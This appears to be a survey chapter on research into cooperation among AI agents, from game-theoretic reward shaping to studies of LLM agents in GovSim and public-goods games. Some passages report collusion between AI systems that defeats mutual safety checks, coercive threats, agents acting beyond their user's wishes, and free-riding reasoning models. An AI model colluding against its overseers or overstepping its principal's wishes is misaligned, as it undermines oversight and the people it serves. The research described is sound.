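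Both games could produce the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, but larger neural networks made agents defect more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explained this by how hard each behaviour was to learn. Aiming a beam at a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and hunting as a pair is harder than hunting alone, so larger networks helped agents learn to defect in Gathering and to cooperate in Wolfpack. The networks were small, with two layers of 32 units by default, and learned one game from scratch, so the result is not evidence that more capable agents in general are kinder or more hostile.

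"Cooperation" also meant different things in the two games. A cooperative agent in Gathering refrains from attacking, while one in Wolfpack joins a hunt that rewards both wolves. Agents in both games give no weight to the other player's reward.

### Adding the other agent's payoff

A designer can supply that concern by changing the reward. Jennings and his colleagues had weighed an agent's interests against its society's in hand-written rules, and the same idea works for a learner if the designer adds *w* times the other agent's payoff to its own. The table applies this to Rosenschein and Genesereth's prisoner's dilemma, in which a lone defector gets 5 and its partner 0:

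| The other agent | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | The agent cooperates if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 3 + 3*w* | 5 | *w* > 2/3 |
| Defects | 5*w* | 1 + *w* | *w* > 1/4 |

The agent needs less concern for others to help a defector than to help a cooperator. Cooperating with a defector lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises the defector's by 4, while cooperating with a cooperator lowers the agent's payoff by 2 and raises the cooperator's by only 3.

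With a weight *w* between 1/4 and 2/3, the agent therefore cooperates with defectors and defects against cooperators. At *w* = 0.5, it gets 0 against a selfish partner, which gets 5, and it gets 5 against a partner that always cooperates. Above 2/3, it cooperates with everyone, so the selfish partner still gets 5. No positive weight makes it cooperate only with cooperators. If the designer cannot also choose the partner's reward, a selfish partner can exploit the agent whenever *w* exceeds 1/4.

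The thresholds are (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *S*) for a cooperating partner and (*P* − *S*)/(*T* − *P*) for a defecting one, so the gap between them depends on the payoffs. Leibo and colleagues' example of a prisoner's dilemma pays a lone defector 4 instead of 5, which puts both thresholds at 1/3. An agent with a weight of 0.5 would cooperate with everyone in that game, but would defect against cooperators if the lone defector's payoff rose to 5. Research on how to sustain cooperation when payoffs change continued in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026).

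Concern for others works much better when agents defect only because they fear their partner will. Alexander Peysakhovich and Adam Lerer reported in 2017 that "prosocial" learners, whose reward includes their partner's, solve such games better than selfish ones. The standard example is the stag hunt. In Leibo and colleagues' version, each player gets 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. A selfish agent cooperates only if it thinks its partner is more likely than not to cooperate. An agent that values its partner's payoff as much as its own always cooperates, because cooperating raises their combined payoff from 3 to 8 if the partner cooperates and from 2 to 3 if the partner defects.

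Its partner cannot exploit this, because a selfish agent that has learned to expect cooperation gets 4 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. A single prosocial agent may therefore be enough to bring both to the better outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, greed alone is enough to make the partner defect.

### Guilt and envy

The next remedy was to make agents dislike unequal results. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, took the idea from a 1999 model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. With *N* agents, agent *i* values its own payoff *r*ᵢ as

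*U*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − α/(*N* − 1) × Σ max(*r*ⱼ − *r*ᵢ, 0) − β/(*N* − 1) × Σ max(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ, 0)

where each sum runs over all the other agents *j*. The α term lowers the agent's reward when others have more than it does, and the β term lowers it when the agent has more than others. Hughes and colleagues call these simple models of envy and guilt.

In the prisoner's dilemma that gives a lone defector 5, an agent with enough guilt cooperates with a cooperator and defects against a defector, which no value of *w* could make it do. Defecting against a cooperator is worth 5 − 5β, which is less than the 3 from cooperating if β is above 0.4. Against a defector, cooperating is worth −5α and defecting is worth 1. Guilt does not affect the choice against a defector because it applies only to an agent that is ahead, and an exploited agent is behind.

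Hughes and colleagues tested groups of five agents in two longer games. In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only if an agent leaves it to clear waste from the water supply, and every agent can then pick them. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and never grow back in an area the agents have stripped. In both games, an agent can fine another, which lowers its own reward by 1 and the other agent's by 50. Since rewards arrive at different times, each agent compares running totals in which older rewards gradually count for less.

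| Game | Effect of guilt | Effect of envy |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | Large improvement when all five agents have it; two of them do most of the cleaning | No improvement |
| Harvest | Small improvement when all five have it | Large improvement, even if only one agent has it |

A guilty agent in Cleanup soon learns that clearing waste gives the others more apples and so reduces its guilt. An envious agent can fine those who do not clean, but the fines do not make cleaning itself more attractive. In Harvest, where agents only need to hold back, a single envious agent could deter greedy ones by fining them, though the fines used up much of the group's gains. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt and envy signals, the benefit disappeared. The signals had helped by penalising an agent when it acted harmfully, long before the resulting shortage of apples.

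An agent that dislikes inequality can reduce it by helping those who have less or by harming those who have more, so neither guilt nor envy is quite benevolence. In a smaller test, guilty agents gave some of their own apples to a player who had none. Envious agents pressed a button that destroyed a richer player's apples, although they gained nothing by it.

Hughes and colleagues judged their guilty agents "quite exploitable", because cooperation in Cleanup required a whole group of them. In the two-agent calculation, by contrast, guilt never leads an agent to help a defector. The results differ because an agent with one partner can withhold help from that partner, while an agent that clears the water supply in Cleanup also helps free riders.

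The method also requires every agent to see the others' running reward totals. Hughes and colleagues objected to a shared reward partly because the group's total might be private, and the same objection applies here. If the agents belonged to rival firms, each firm would have a reason to understate its own agent's gains, so that the penalty other agents receive for being ahead would lead them to help it.

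### Agents that act as they wish others would

Istrate (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, pointed out that adding concern for others to an agent's utility leaves out other things that matter, such as what the agent has to know before it acts. He examined "Kantian" agents, which choose the action that would give them the highest payoff if everyone took it. Such an agent cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma, like the Stanford group's agents that assumed others would act as they did. It shares their weakness of cooperating whether or not its partner reasons the same way.

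A group made up entirely of Kantian agents can still fail. In one of Istrate's games, two agents get 5 each if both choose action C or both choose action E, so the two actions are equally good by the Kantian test. If one picks C and the other E, they get 1 and 2, the worst payoffs in the game for both. Istrate proved that for a class of symmetric games with *k* agents and *r* equally good Kantian actions, choosing among those actions without coordination can reduce the expected payoff by a factor of up to *r*^(*k*−1). With three agents and two such actions, each agent's expected payoff may be only a quarter of what it could have been with coordination.

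## Cooperative AI as a research field since 2020

Researchers who gave agents guilt, envy or concern for others were changing the agents' preferences. In December 2020, Allan Dafoe of the University of Oxford and seven co-authors at DeepMind proposed a field that would leave the choice of preferences to other researchers. In their paper, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, they asked how AI could help people and machines improve their joint welfare, whatever their preferences. Four of the eight had worked on the guilty and envious agents two years earlier.

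### Joint welfare

Some Cooperative AI researchers describe cooperation as actions that give the parties a better result than they might otherwise have had. Economists call a change that leaves somebody better off and nobody worse off a Pareto improvement. This standard suits agents with different principals because it doesn't require comparing one party's gains with another's.

It also excludes some kinds of help. Suppose the first of three rival delivery robots clears a carton from a shared corridor. This takes it 5 units of time longer than steering around the carton, but saves the other two robots 5 units each. Because the first robot is worse off, this is not a Pareto improvement. It becomes one if each of the other two gives the first robot something worth 3 units, which leaves the first robot 1 unit better off and the others 2 units each. Dafoe and colleagues mention a weaker standard,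 Kaldor-Hicks efficiency, which requires only that such compensation be possible. Clearing the carton for nothing meets this standard, but they are mainly interested in arrangements that everyone has a reason to join.

They defined the field narrowly so that "Cooperative AI" would not become another name for trustworthy or beneficial AI. It still covered a wide range of subjects, including self-driving cars and personal assistants, as well as translation software, voting systems and other tools that help people cooperate.

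The proposal partly criticized machine learning, whose best-known multi-agent successes, in chess, Go, poker and StarCraft, came from two-player games of pure conflict. These games are convenient because an optimal strategy guarantees a minimum average result against any opponent. But in a cooperative game, a strategy that works with one partner may fail with another.

To measure the imbalance, Dafoe and colleagues sorted multiagent papers by keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma" and counted how often researchers in different fields cited each kind. In machine learning and reinforcement learning, about 10 to 15 percent of citations to multiagent work went to papers on pure conflict, compared with 2 percent in economics and 4 percent in other multiagent research. They call their keywords a rough proxy, and even in machine learning most of the citations went to papers not classed as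 pure conflict. Still, the large gap between fields suggests that older multiagent research never had the bias toward conflict that Cooperative AI set out to correct.

### Understanding, communication, commitment and institutions

Dafoe and colleagues organised the research around four capabilities and used small games to show why each is necessary.

In the easiest case, understanding the other agent's preferences is enough for cooperation. Suppose two researchers are choosing between problems C and D. The first always prefers C, while the second only wants them to work on the same problem. The second gets 1 if they choose the same problem, 0 if it works on D alone and −0.1 if it works on C alone. Without knowing the first researcher's preferences, the second should choose C only if it thinks the first is at least 52 percent likely to do so. Once it knows those preferences, it can confidently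 choose C.

In a stag hunt, players who know each other's payoffs perfectly may still fail to cooperate, because neither wants to hunt the stag alone. Communication helps because a player who announces "stag" and is believed will want to keep its word, so the other has good reason to believe it.

Talk is less useful in the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Both have a reason to claim that they will drive straight, whatever they intend. Commitment means making such a claim credible, for instance by disabling one's own steering.

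Whether a commitment produces cooperation also depends on whether it is conditional. In the agenda's prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each agent 1 and mutual defection gives each 0, while a lone defector gets 1.5 and its partner loses 0.5. If one agent commits to cooperate unconditionally, the other gets 1.5 by defecting and 1 by cooperating, so it defects. If the first agent commits to cooperate only if the other does, the other gets 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so it cooperates. Rosenschein and Genesereth's offers were conditional in this way, binding an agent only if the other had made the same offer.

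The agenda defines institutions broadly to include conventions, norms, reputation systems and courts. They can make promises binding or change the game so that promises are unnecessary. One simple change is to let the same agents meet again. In this dilemma, cooperating is the best reply to a partner that plays tit-for-tat if the chance of another round is always at least one third. The agents then play at least 1.5 rounds on average, so cooperating throughout earns at least as much as a single successful defection.

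### Collusion and coercion

Dafoe and colleagues warned that agents may cooperate at the expense of outsiders. For example, reputation systems help drug dealers do business on anonymous markets, and pricing programs may keep prices high without communicating. Both count as successful cooperation if joint welfare includes only the cooperating parties.

Agents can also use the four capabilities to coerce others. An agent that understands another's preferences knows what to threaten, and an agent that can commit to a promise can usually commit to a threat. In the game of chicken, for example, a driver who removes the steering wheel prevents a crash by forcing the other driver to give way.

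The authors still offered the hypothesis that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill do more good than harm. They argued that gains from cooperation add up, while gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, much as two chess players who both train remain evenly matched. They also pointed to the growth of larger cooperative groups in biological and cultural evolution. The chess comparison works only if everyone improves together. If one company's agents learn to make credible threats long before anyone else's, nothing cancels their advantage. The authors thought the argument was strongest for coercion that merely transfers wealth. They relied on deterrence to address threats of destruction, with nuclear weapons as their example.

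### Vertical and horizontal cooperation

In the agenda, Dafoe and colleagues call the relationship between a machine and the person it serves vertical, because the person's wishes take priority. Alignment is the task of getting the machine to pursue those wishes. If it succeeds, the two have a pure common interest, which Dafoe and colleagues treat as an edge case of cooperation. Their field focuses on horizontal cooperation, among several principals whose preferences all count. For example, two automated secretaries arranging a meeting face a horizontal problem when they bargain over the time, while ensuring that each serves its owner is a vertical problem.

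"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" (2020) takes agents' fundamental preferences as given and leaves shaping them largely outside the field. Earlier researchers in distributed problem solving instead gave every node the preferences that the network needed and then worked on coordination.

### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, introduced the leading formal model of vertical cooperation, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. A person and a machine act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on the state of the world, their actions and a parameter θ that represents the person's preferences. The person knows θ, but the machine starts with only a probability for each possible value and revises these probabilities as it watches the person act.

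Suppose a delivery robot's manager cares either about speed, with probability 0.6, or about careful handling, with probability 0.4. The robot and the manager both receive these payoffs:

| | Manager cares about speed | Manager cares about handling |
|---|---|---|
| Robot drives fast | 10 | −10 |
| Robot drives slowly | 4 | 6 |

Driving fast has an average payoff of 2, and driving slowly 4.8. If the robot asks the manager first, it gets 10 or 6, minus 1 for asking, which averages 7.4, so it asks. The manager has no reason to mislead it, because a wrong answer would lower the manager's own payoff.

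Bernstein and colleagues had proved that planning for a team with a shared reward and partial information is NEXP-complete in general. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that assistance games are easier because they can be turned into planning problems for a single agent with incomplete information, since only the person's preferences are hidden, and only from the machine. They also proved that a person who acts as if alone may not get the best result for the pair. The person may do better by teaching the robot, for example by handling a parcel with exaggerated care while it watches.

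A machine in an assistance game is benevolent towards one person in the shared-goal sense. The Contract Net's designers wrote the common goal into every node, whereas this machine has to learn what the goal is. It may not be benevolent in the compliance sense, because it treats an order as evidence of what the person wants and may have reason to think the order was a mistake.

The model does not extend easily to rivals. If the robot meets a competitor's robot at a narrow door and asks how urgent its parcel is, the competitor gains by overstating the urgency. The robot can ask its own manager without this problem because they share a payoff. With the competitor, the robot needs something like the Clarke tax or a binding agreement.

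There is some overlap between the two subjects in the work of Dafoe and colleagues. They discuss assistance games in their section on understanding other agents' preferences, and cite other researchers' paper on the method, which was presented at the 2020 Cooperative AI workshop.

### The case for and against taking preferences as given

The division protects principals. A firm that buys a delivery robot expects it to work for the firm, and a robot that spends its time clearing corridors for competitors may be failing its owner. Concern for others can be a form of disloyalty if a designer adds it without the owner's consent.

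Alignment would also leave the horizontal problem unsolved. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that agents that faithfully serve people with conflicting interests will themselves be in conflict. No company can choose the goals of a competitor's agent, so methods that work for agents with any preferences have the widest use. Joint welfare is also much more clearly defined when preferences are fixed. If researchers could alter what agents want, they could make any group agree by changing its members' preferences.

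A trained agent's preferences, however, depend on the reward and training data that people chose for it. The experiments with guilt and envy had shown that these choices can determine whether a group cooperates. Dafoe and colleagues cite those experiments in a list of work on how social norms emerge, but do not use them as evidence that designers should shape preferences.

The objection is stronger for agents built on large general-purpose models. Hammond and colleagues note that many systems now derive from the same model. A developer that trains such a model to keep promises to strangers, or never to make threats, may be deciding how the agents on both sides of a negotiation behave. Different principals set the agents' tasks, but in this respect the agents have one designer, like the nodes of the vehicle-monitoring network. This weakens the 1985 argument that nobody can give agents with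 different owners a common disposition.

Studying the harmful uses of cooperative skills is also hard without asking what agents are inclined to do. Dafoe and colleagues called for tests of AI agents' "coercive disposition" and for decisions about how AI should behave with respect to deception and threats, both of which concern an agent's character as much as its abilities. Five years later, Hammond and colleagues still left alignment out of their scope, but listed "cooperative dispositions" among the research directions for preventing conflict. They also listed bad dispositions that agents may acquire from competition or human data.

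The division works well for the goals a principal sets, such as delivering parcels on time, but less well for how an agent pursues them, which principals rarely specify and developers largely determine. Voluntary benevolence concerns how an agent pursues its goals. Whether a robot with a few minutes to spare should push a carton aside for a stranger is a minor question both for alignment, which focuses on the robot's owner, and for Cooperative AI, which is about finding deals that benefit every party.

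### What the 2020 agenda took from earlier research

The agenda's bibliography shows which parts of the earlier argument its authors used. The entries under seven of the main participants are as follows, with Shoham and Tennenholtz sharing three:

| Researcher | Entries | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey Rosenschein | 4 | Rules for negotiation, voting, a test of reputation systems |
| Sarit Kraus | 5 | Negotiation, a program that plays the board game Diplomacy, security |
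| Cristiano Castelfranchi | 5 | Norms, trust, social action |
| Sandip Sen | 2 | Trust, the emergence of conventions |
| Michael Huhns | 0 | |
| Yoav Shoham | 5 | Social laws and conventions, learning, a textbook |
| Moshe Tennenholtz | 8 | Social laws and conventions, programs that read each other, mediators |

The agenda cites Rosenschein's *Rules of Encounter* to support its remark that multiagent researchers had long recommended mechanism design. It does not use the word "benevolence", and it does not cite his 1985 paper that named the benevolence assumption, Sen's experiments on returning favours, or the work on SharedPlans, STEAM and the theory of joint intentions.

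Of the work they acknowledge, Dafoe and colleagues draw most on Kraus's 1997 article, which they credit with several of the dimensions they use: how far interests coincide, whether the parties can build institutions, the number and kinds of agents, and the resources that communication and computation require. They also cite Smith's 1980 Contract Net Protocol, but only in lists of work on negotiation, although its nodes shared a single goal.

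Most of the missing works are about whether and when an agent should help, while most of those included are about how agents with settled interests can reach agreement. One would expect this selection from authors who take preferences as given, and it does not prove that they were unaware of the missing works. They call the relevant literature vast and say that they review it only briefly.

The change of emphasis came largely from inside the older field. The eight authors say that most of them have a background in multi-agent research, and they also call themselves "especially impressed by and immersed in" deep learning and reinforcement learning. One of them, Kate Larson, and Tuomas Sandholm had written together on bargaining. Sandholm had earlier extended the Contract Net with Victor Lesser.

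Later authors have kept some of these connections. Hammond and colleagues cite the work on ad hoc teams and Shoham and Tennenholtz's 1992 paper on designing norms. *Colosseum* (2026), a paper on auditing collusion among cooperating agents, cites a 1998 survey of agent research by Nicholas Jennings, Katia Sycara and Michael Wooldridge. It also cites a system for safety studies that revives the blackboard, a shared store where programs in some of the earliest multiagent AI systems posted partial results.

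### Programs that read each other

The agreements in Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004), which the 2020 agenda cites, need no enforcer, unlike Rosenschein and Genesereth's deals. Each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If both players do so, both cooperate and get 3 each. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither player gains by changing programs. Each program can check that the other reasons as it does, which the Stanford group's agents had to assume.

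But these programs cooperate only with exact copies, so two programs that behave identically but differ by a single comma will defect against each other. In *Robust cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma* (2014), Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano and colleagues replaced the comparison with a search for a proof. Each program cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. This looks circular, since each program's choice depends on the other's, but a theorem of the logician Martin Löb resolves the problem. If a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. Here, the statement is that both programs cooperate. If it were provable, each program would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both cooperate. Andrew Critch (2019)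 extended the result to programs with limited computing power.

These methods rely on inspecting code instead of enforcing promises. Firms would have to show competitors their programs and convince them that those are the programs they actually run. The agenda mentions trusted hardware and contracts that computers execute automatically as possible aids to commitment. Large neural networks are harder to inspect, because reading their millions or billions of numbers does not reveal what they will do the way reading a few lines of code does.

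Hammond and colleagues are more wary of commitment than Dafoe and colleagues were in the 2020 agenda. They list ways to make commitment easier, such as letting agents simulate each other, but they also list threats, extortion and mistaken commitments among the risks, and propose limiting agents' power to commit. In the game of Chicken, for example, two drivers who both commit to going straight will crash, although either commitment alone would have prevented a collision.

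### Norms that agents learn

The 2020 agenda describes Shoham and Tennenholtz's social laws, which a designer imposes in advance, and calls for agents that can also recognise, follow and help enforce norms nobody wrote down for them.

One of its examples is a 2020 experiment by Raphael Köster, Hadfield-Menell, Gillian Hadfield and Joel Leibo. Their agents gathered berries, some of which were poisonous, but the poison acted only later, so it was hard to learn which berries to avoid. When a taboo covered the poisonous berries and agents could punish anyone who ate them, the agents learned sooner, because punishment came long before the illness. The experimenters then added a "silly rule", a second taboo against a harmless berry. This gave agents more practice at punishing and complying, and they learned to do both faster and more reliably. As with the guilty agents in Cleanup, much of the improvement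 came from an early signal. The agents learned to uphold norms, but the experimenters chose those norms and rewarded agents for punishing violations.

Agents that learn norms in separate groups may learn incompatible ones. Hammond and colleagues adapted one language model to American driving rules, under which drivers move right for an emergency vehicle, and another to Indian rules, under which they move left. Together, the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The test is small and the experimenters built the clash into it, so it does not show how often such failures will occur. It does illustrate that social laws help only if the agents that meet follow the same ones.

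### Payments between learners

An employer using one of Kraus's incentive contracts has to work out the right payment in advance. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020), Jiachen Yang and colleagues instead had agents learn what rewards to give each other, taking into account how a reward would change the recipient's future behaviour. These agents did better than ordinary reinforcement learners in several mixed-motive games, often by arriving at a nearly ideal division of labour.

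A gift of this kind differs from a contract because the recipient promises nothing and the giver can stop at any time. A binding contract can be simpler. Suppose both agents in Rosenschein and Genesereth's prisoner's dilemma agree that a lone defector will pay its partner 2.5. If its partner cooperates, an agent then gets 3 by cooperating and 2.5 by defecting. If its partner defects, it gets 2.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperating is better in either case, and both agents have reason to sign because they would otherwise get 1 each. The payment stays within the group, unlike the Clarke tax.

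Yang's agents incentivize each other by directly changing the reward signals that the others learn from. Deployed agents normally cannot alter each other's training, so they would have to offer something the other agent's principal values, such as money or work. Hammond and colleagues describe extending these methods to the most advanced models as future research.

### The Cooperative AI Foundation and the 2025 risk report

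The new field soon had its own organisation, the Cooperative AI Foundation. It started with a $15 million grant from the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Macroscopic Ventures), according to its entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. One of the Foundation's first grants provided $500,000 for a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University under Vincent Conitzer, a game theorist whose work on voting and commitment the 2020 agenda had cited. The Foundation later returned to the agenda's warning about coercion, and is funding Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University to develop practical measures of AI systems' coercive capabilities. Some of these capabilities, such as making commitments credible, are also essential for cooperation.

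The Foundation's first technical report was the 2025 study by Hammond and colleagues. Its 44 authors include Larson, Leibo and Edward Hughes from the 2020 group. The agenda had asked what skills agents need in order to cooperate, while the report asks how groups of advanced agents go wrong. It sorts the failures by the agents' objectives and by whether anyone wants them to cooperate:

| Failure | Agents' objectives | What goes wrong |
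|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same | They do not manage to work together |
| Conflict | Different but overlapping | They miss an outcome that would be better for all of them |
| Collusion | Set up to compete | They cooperate when they should not |

The paper describes seven factors that can lead to these failures. Agents may have private information, or be unable to make credible promises. Small errors can spread through a network of agents. Systems that adapt to each other can fall into harmful feedback loops, as trading programs may have done in the 2010 stock-market "flash crash". Competition can favour undesirable behaviour. A group may develop goals or abilities that none of its members has, and attackers can exploit the connections between agents.

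Miscoordination was the main practical problem for the builders of the Contract Net and the vehicle-monitoring network. Hammond and colleagues expect it to recede as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. Conflict and collusion may get worse as agents improve, because in those cases the agents' own objectives are at odds with the desired result, and more capable agents may pursue those objectives more effectively.

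Helpfulness between AI systems can also undermine safety. Some proposals for making AI safer have one system check or argue against another, and the check fails if the systems help each other. Hammond and colleagues list this kind of collusion among the implications of multi-agent risks for AI safety. Early researchers who made agents benevolent worried that the agents might get in each other's way, but had no reason to worry that they might side with each other against the designer.

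### The field in 2026

Public and private funders, including the British government research agency ARIA, have since joined the Foundation. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) offered grants of up to $1 million each for research on the risks of large populations of agents that belong to many different parties. The announcement acknowledges that most cases today involve teams of agents under a single operator. In this respect, current practice is closer to distributed problem solving than to the open systems that critics of that approach wanted to prepare for, and researchers again have to anticipate problems between agents with different owners before such encounters are common.

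Teams of agents with a single operator have already caused trouble, however. Will Anderson, a strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, points out that recent safety incidents were notably multi-agent. His examples include the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and an espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude. Neither case fits the horizontal picture, in which agents bargain on behalf of different principals.

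Collusion has become a prominent subject. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026) introduces 14 doctoral students, chosen from 240 applications. One of them will look for the mechanisms inside models that let agents coordinate secretly. Another will build a test environment with decoy agents that try to draw others into collusion, so that overseers can learn to recognise it.

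Other researchers are still working on the older problem of getting agents to cooperate at all. CoopEval, a framework that Emanuel Tewolde presented on the Foundation's website, compares mechanisms for sustaining cooperation by testing them on language-model agents in social dilemmas. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, which appeared in October 2026 with support from the US Army Research Office and the National Science Foundation, cites CoopEval alongside the 2020 agenda and the 2025 risk report. Its subtitle describes the task as "reverse-engineering" multiagent cooperation, which the builders of the Contract Net did not need to do because they had programmed the cooperation themselves.

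## Helpful language-model agents among other agents, 2023 to 2026

The Contract Net's nodes helped one another by following procedures that its builders wrote. Agents built on a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text, are instead shaped by further training and a written prompt. The model's developer trains it to give answers that people rate highly, and the agent's builder then adds a system prompt, a standing instruction that describes the agent's job. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a prompt instructing an agent to be a helpful assistant, never cause harm, respect its user's privacy and be polite.

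A helpful language-model agent is close to benevolent in the compliance sense, because it tries to do what a message asks unless it has learned to refuse that kind of request. In the 1990s, researchers had objected that an agent that does whatever others ask is not autonomous. Developers of chat assistants had little reason to take up this argument, because a chat assistant deals with one person at a time and is meant to do what that person asks. From about 2023, however, researchers and companies began to connect language models to one another, so agents also received requests from other agents.

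### Requests from another principal's agent

*Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa, La Malfa et al., 2025) points out that developers train language models in isolation to answer users, not to interact with each other. This training does not settle whom an agent should help when there is a second principal. Suppose a rival's agent asks a courier firm's agent when the firm's next parcel is due. The question reaches the model as text, just as the firm's own instructions do, and the helpful response is to answer it. The firm may benefit if the rival then keeps the corridor clear, or it may lose a customer. A prompt like the one above gives the agent little guidance because it does not rank the parties' requests.

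An agent can also do more for a stranger than the stranger wants. *Agentifying Agentic AI* (Dignum and Dignum, 2025) gives the example of someone who hopes to avoid a visitor and has an assistant ask the host's assistant when the visitor will arrive. The host's assistant should answer only if it can look up the time. If it instead asks the visitor and explains who wants to know, it creates the awkward situation the person was trying to avoid.

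The same readiness to act can harm an agent's own user. Dignum and Dignum describe an agent that has to arrange a meeting with a particular person, finds that person busy, and books one with someone else who is free. They argue that an unwanted action can be worse than no action, because other agents may build on it before the user notices.

An operator that runs all the agents can give them a common goal in the prompt. In one example from Bădică and colleagues, the prompt describes several agents as a team of expert researchers who must produce the best possible report together. This is benevolence in the shared-goal sense, and it lasts as long as the job. Bădică and colleagues caution that no experimental evidence supports expecting such a prompt to work every time. Agents may also fail to keep to their roles. La Malfa and colleagues report that the developers of a system called Camel noticed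 its two models sometimes swapping roles or getting stuck in endless exchanges of messages.

An operator's prompt does not control other operators' agents. To find out how models treat others without being given a goal, researchers have had them play games that economists use to study people.

### Five agents and a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation that much of this work builds on. In its main version, five agents running the same language model share a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch, then learns what the others caught and can discuss it with them. The remaining stock doubles, up to 100 tons, but collapses if less than 5 tons are left. Two other versions replace the fish with pasture and with clean river water.

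The five agents can each catch 10 tons a month from a full lake indefinitely, because the remaining 50 tons grow back to 100. Each agent then has 120 tons after twelve months. If each agent catches 15 tons in the first month instead, the remaining 25 tons grow to 50. When all five try to catch 15 tons again, they empty the lake, and each ends up with a total of 25 tons.

Piatti and colleagues wrote the instructions to avoid encouraging either cooperation or greed, and ran each model 15 times, five times in each version. Groups using GPT-4o kept the resource going for all twelve months in 8 of the 15 runs, compared with 7 for Claude 3 Opus and 6 for GPT-4-turbo. Groups using eight of the thirteen models in the main comparison never kept it going that long. With several of those eight models, the group finished with 20 tons per agent, which means it had taken everything in the first month.

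Piatti and colleagues attribute most of these failures, which look like greed, to poor foresight. In one test, they added a sentence to the prompt with the information that the resource will shrink if everyone takes more than a specified amount. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes this sentence. Groups with this prompt survived significantly longer, which suggests that the agents had not simply preferred a large catch now to a lasting supply. The result does not show that they cared about each other, since a purely selfish agent also benefits from a lake that lasts.

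Piatti and colleagues present the sentence as universalization, a form of moral reasoning in which one asks what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Istrate's Kantian agents choose their actions by a similar test. But the sentence also gives the agent the result of the arithmetic, and that alone could explain much of the improvement.

Agents that could communicate also overused the resource 21 percent less, and 62 percent of what they wrote was negotiation. Piatti and colleagues then added a newcomer to groups of four GPT-4o agents and told it to maximise its own profit without regard for the others. The number of runs that lasted twelve months fell from 8 to 5, and the average gain per agent fell from 66 to 34.8. The newcomer's selfishness came entirely from its prompt, and in one run the others persuaded it to catch less.

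Later researchers changed the game's rules. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out that all agents in GovSim have the same role and the same right to fish. Its own simulation gives one agent the formal right to take everything left in the pool. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents write rules for their fishery and vote on them, and the program carries out the rules they adopt. When fish were abundant, this self-government raised by 22.5 percentage points the share of runs in which all five agents survived, but the advantage disappeared when the harvest could not support them all.

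This is to be expected of agreements among agents that each want to survive. While there is enough for everyone, a limit on fishing leaves all five agents better off than a collapse would. Once someone has to go without, no rule can benefit every agent, so the group needs at least one that will accept a loss for the others.

### Reasoning models and free-riding

In 2025, two studies suggested that models cooperate less when they reason at length before answering. Both used public-goods games, in which each player can keep its money or put it into a common fund that grows and then pays out equally to everyone.

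Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, had four players decide once whether to contribute their endowment. The fund doubled what it received, so a player who put in 100 points got 50 back and gave the other three 50 each. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model contributed:

| Developer and models | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
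|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4o and o1 | 96 | 20 |
| Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek: V3 and R1 | 23 | 0 |
| Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 99 | 93 |

Contributions fell in every row, but by very different amounts. DeepSeek-V3 rarely contributed even without extended reasoning, while Claude nearly always contributed even with it. GPT-4o and o1 are separate models, so reasoning may not be the only cause of the difference between them.

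Li and Shirado tested cause and effect better by using only GPT-4o and making it work through the decision in steps. With fifteen steps, it contributed in 33 percent of trials instead of 96 percent. But GPT-4o had generated the steps itself, and in one trial the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". That step gave the decision a stated goal, so a model that then keeps its money may only be following the text.

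Li and Shirado put two GPT-4o agents and two o1 agents in a group for ten rounds. Cooperation started at about 58 percent and settled below 50 percent. The o1 agents earned more than their GPT-4o partners by free-riding on their contributions. But groups of only o1 agents earned an average of 740 points, compared with 3,932 for groups of only GPT-4o agents. Sen's selfish couriers had likewise gained only as long as there were others to exploit.

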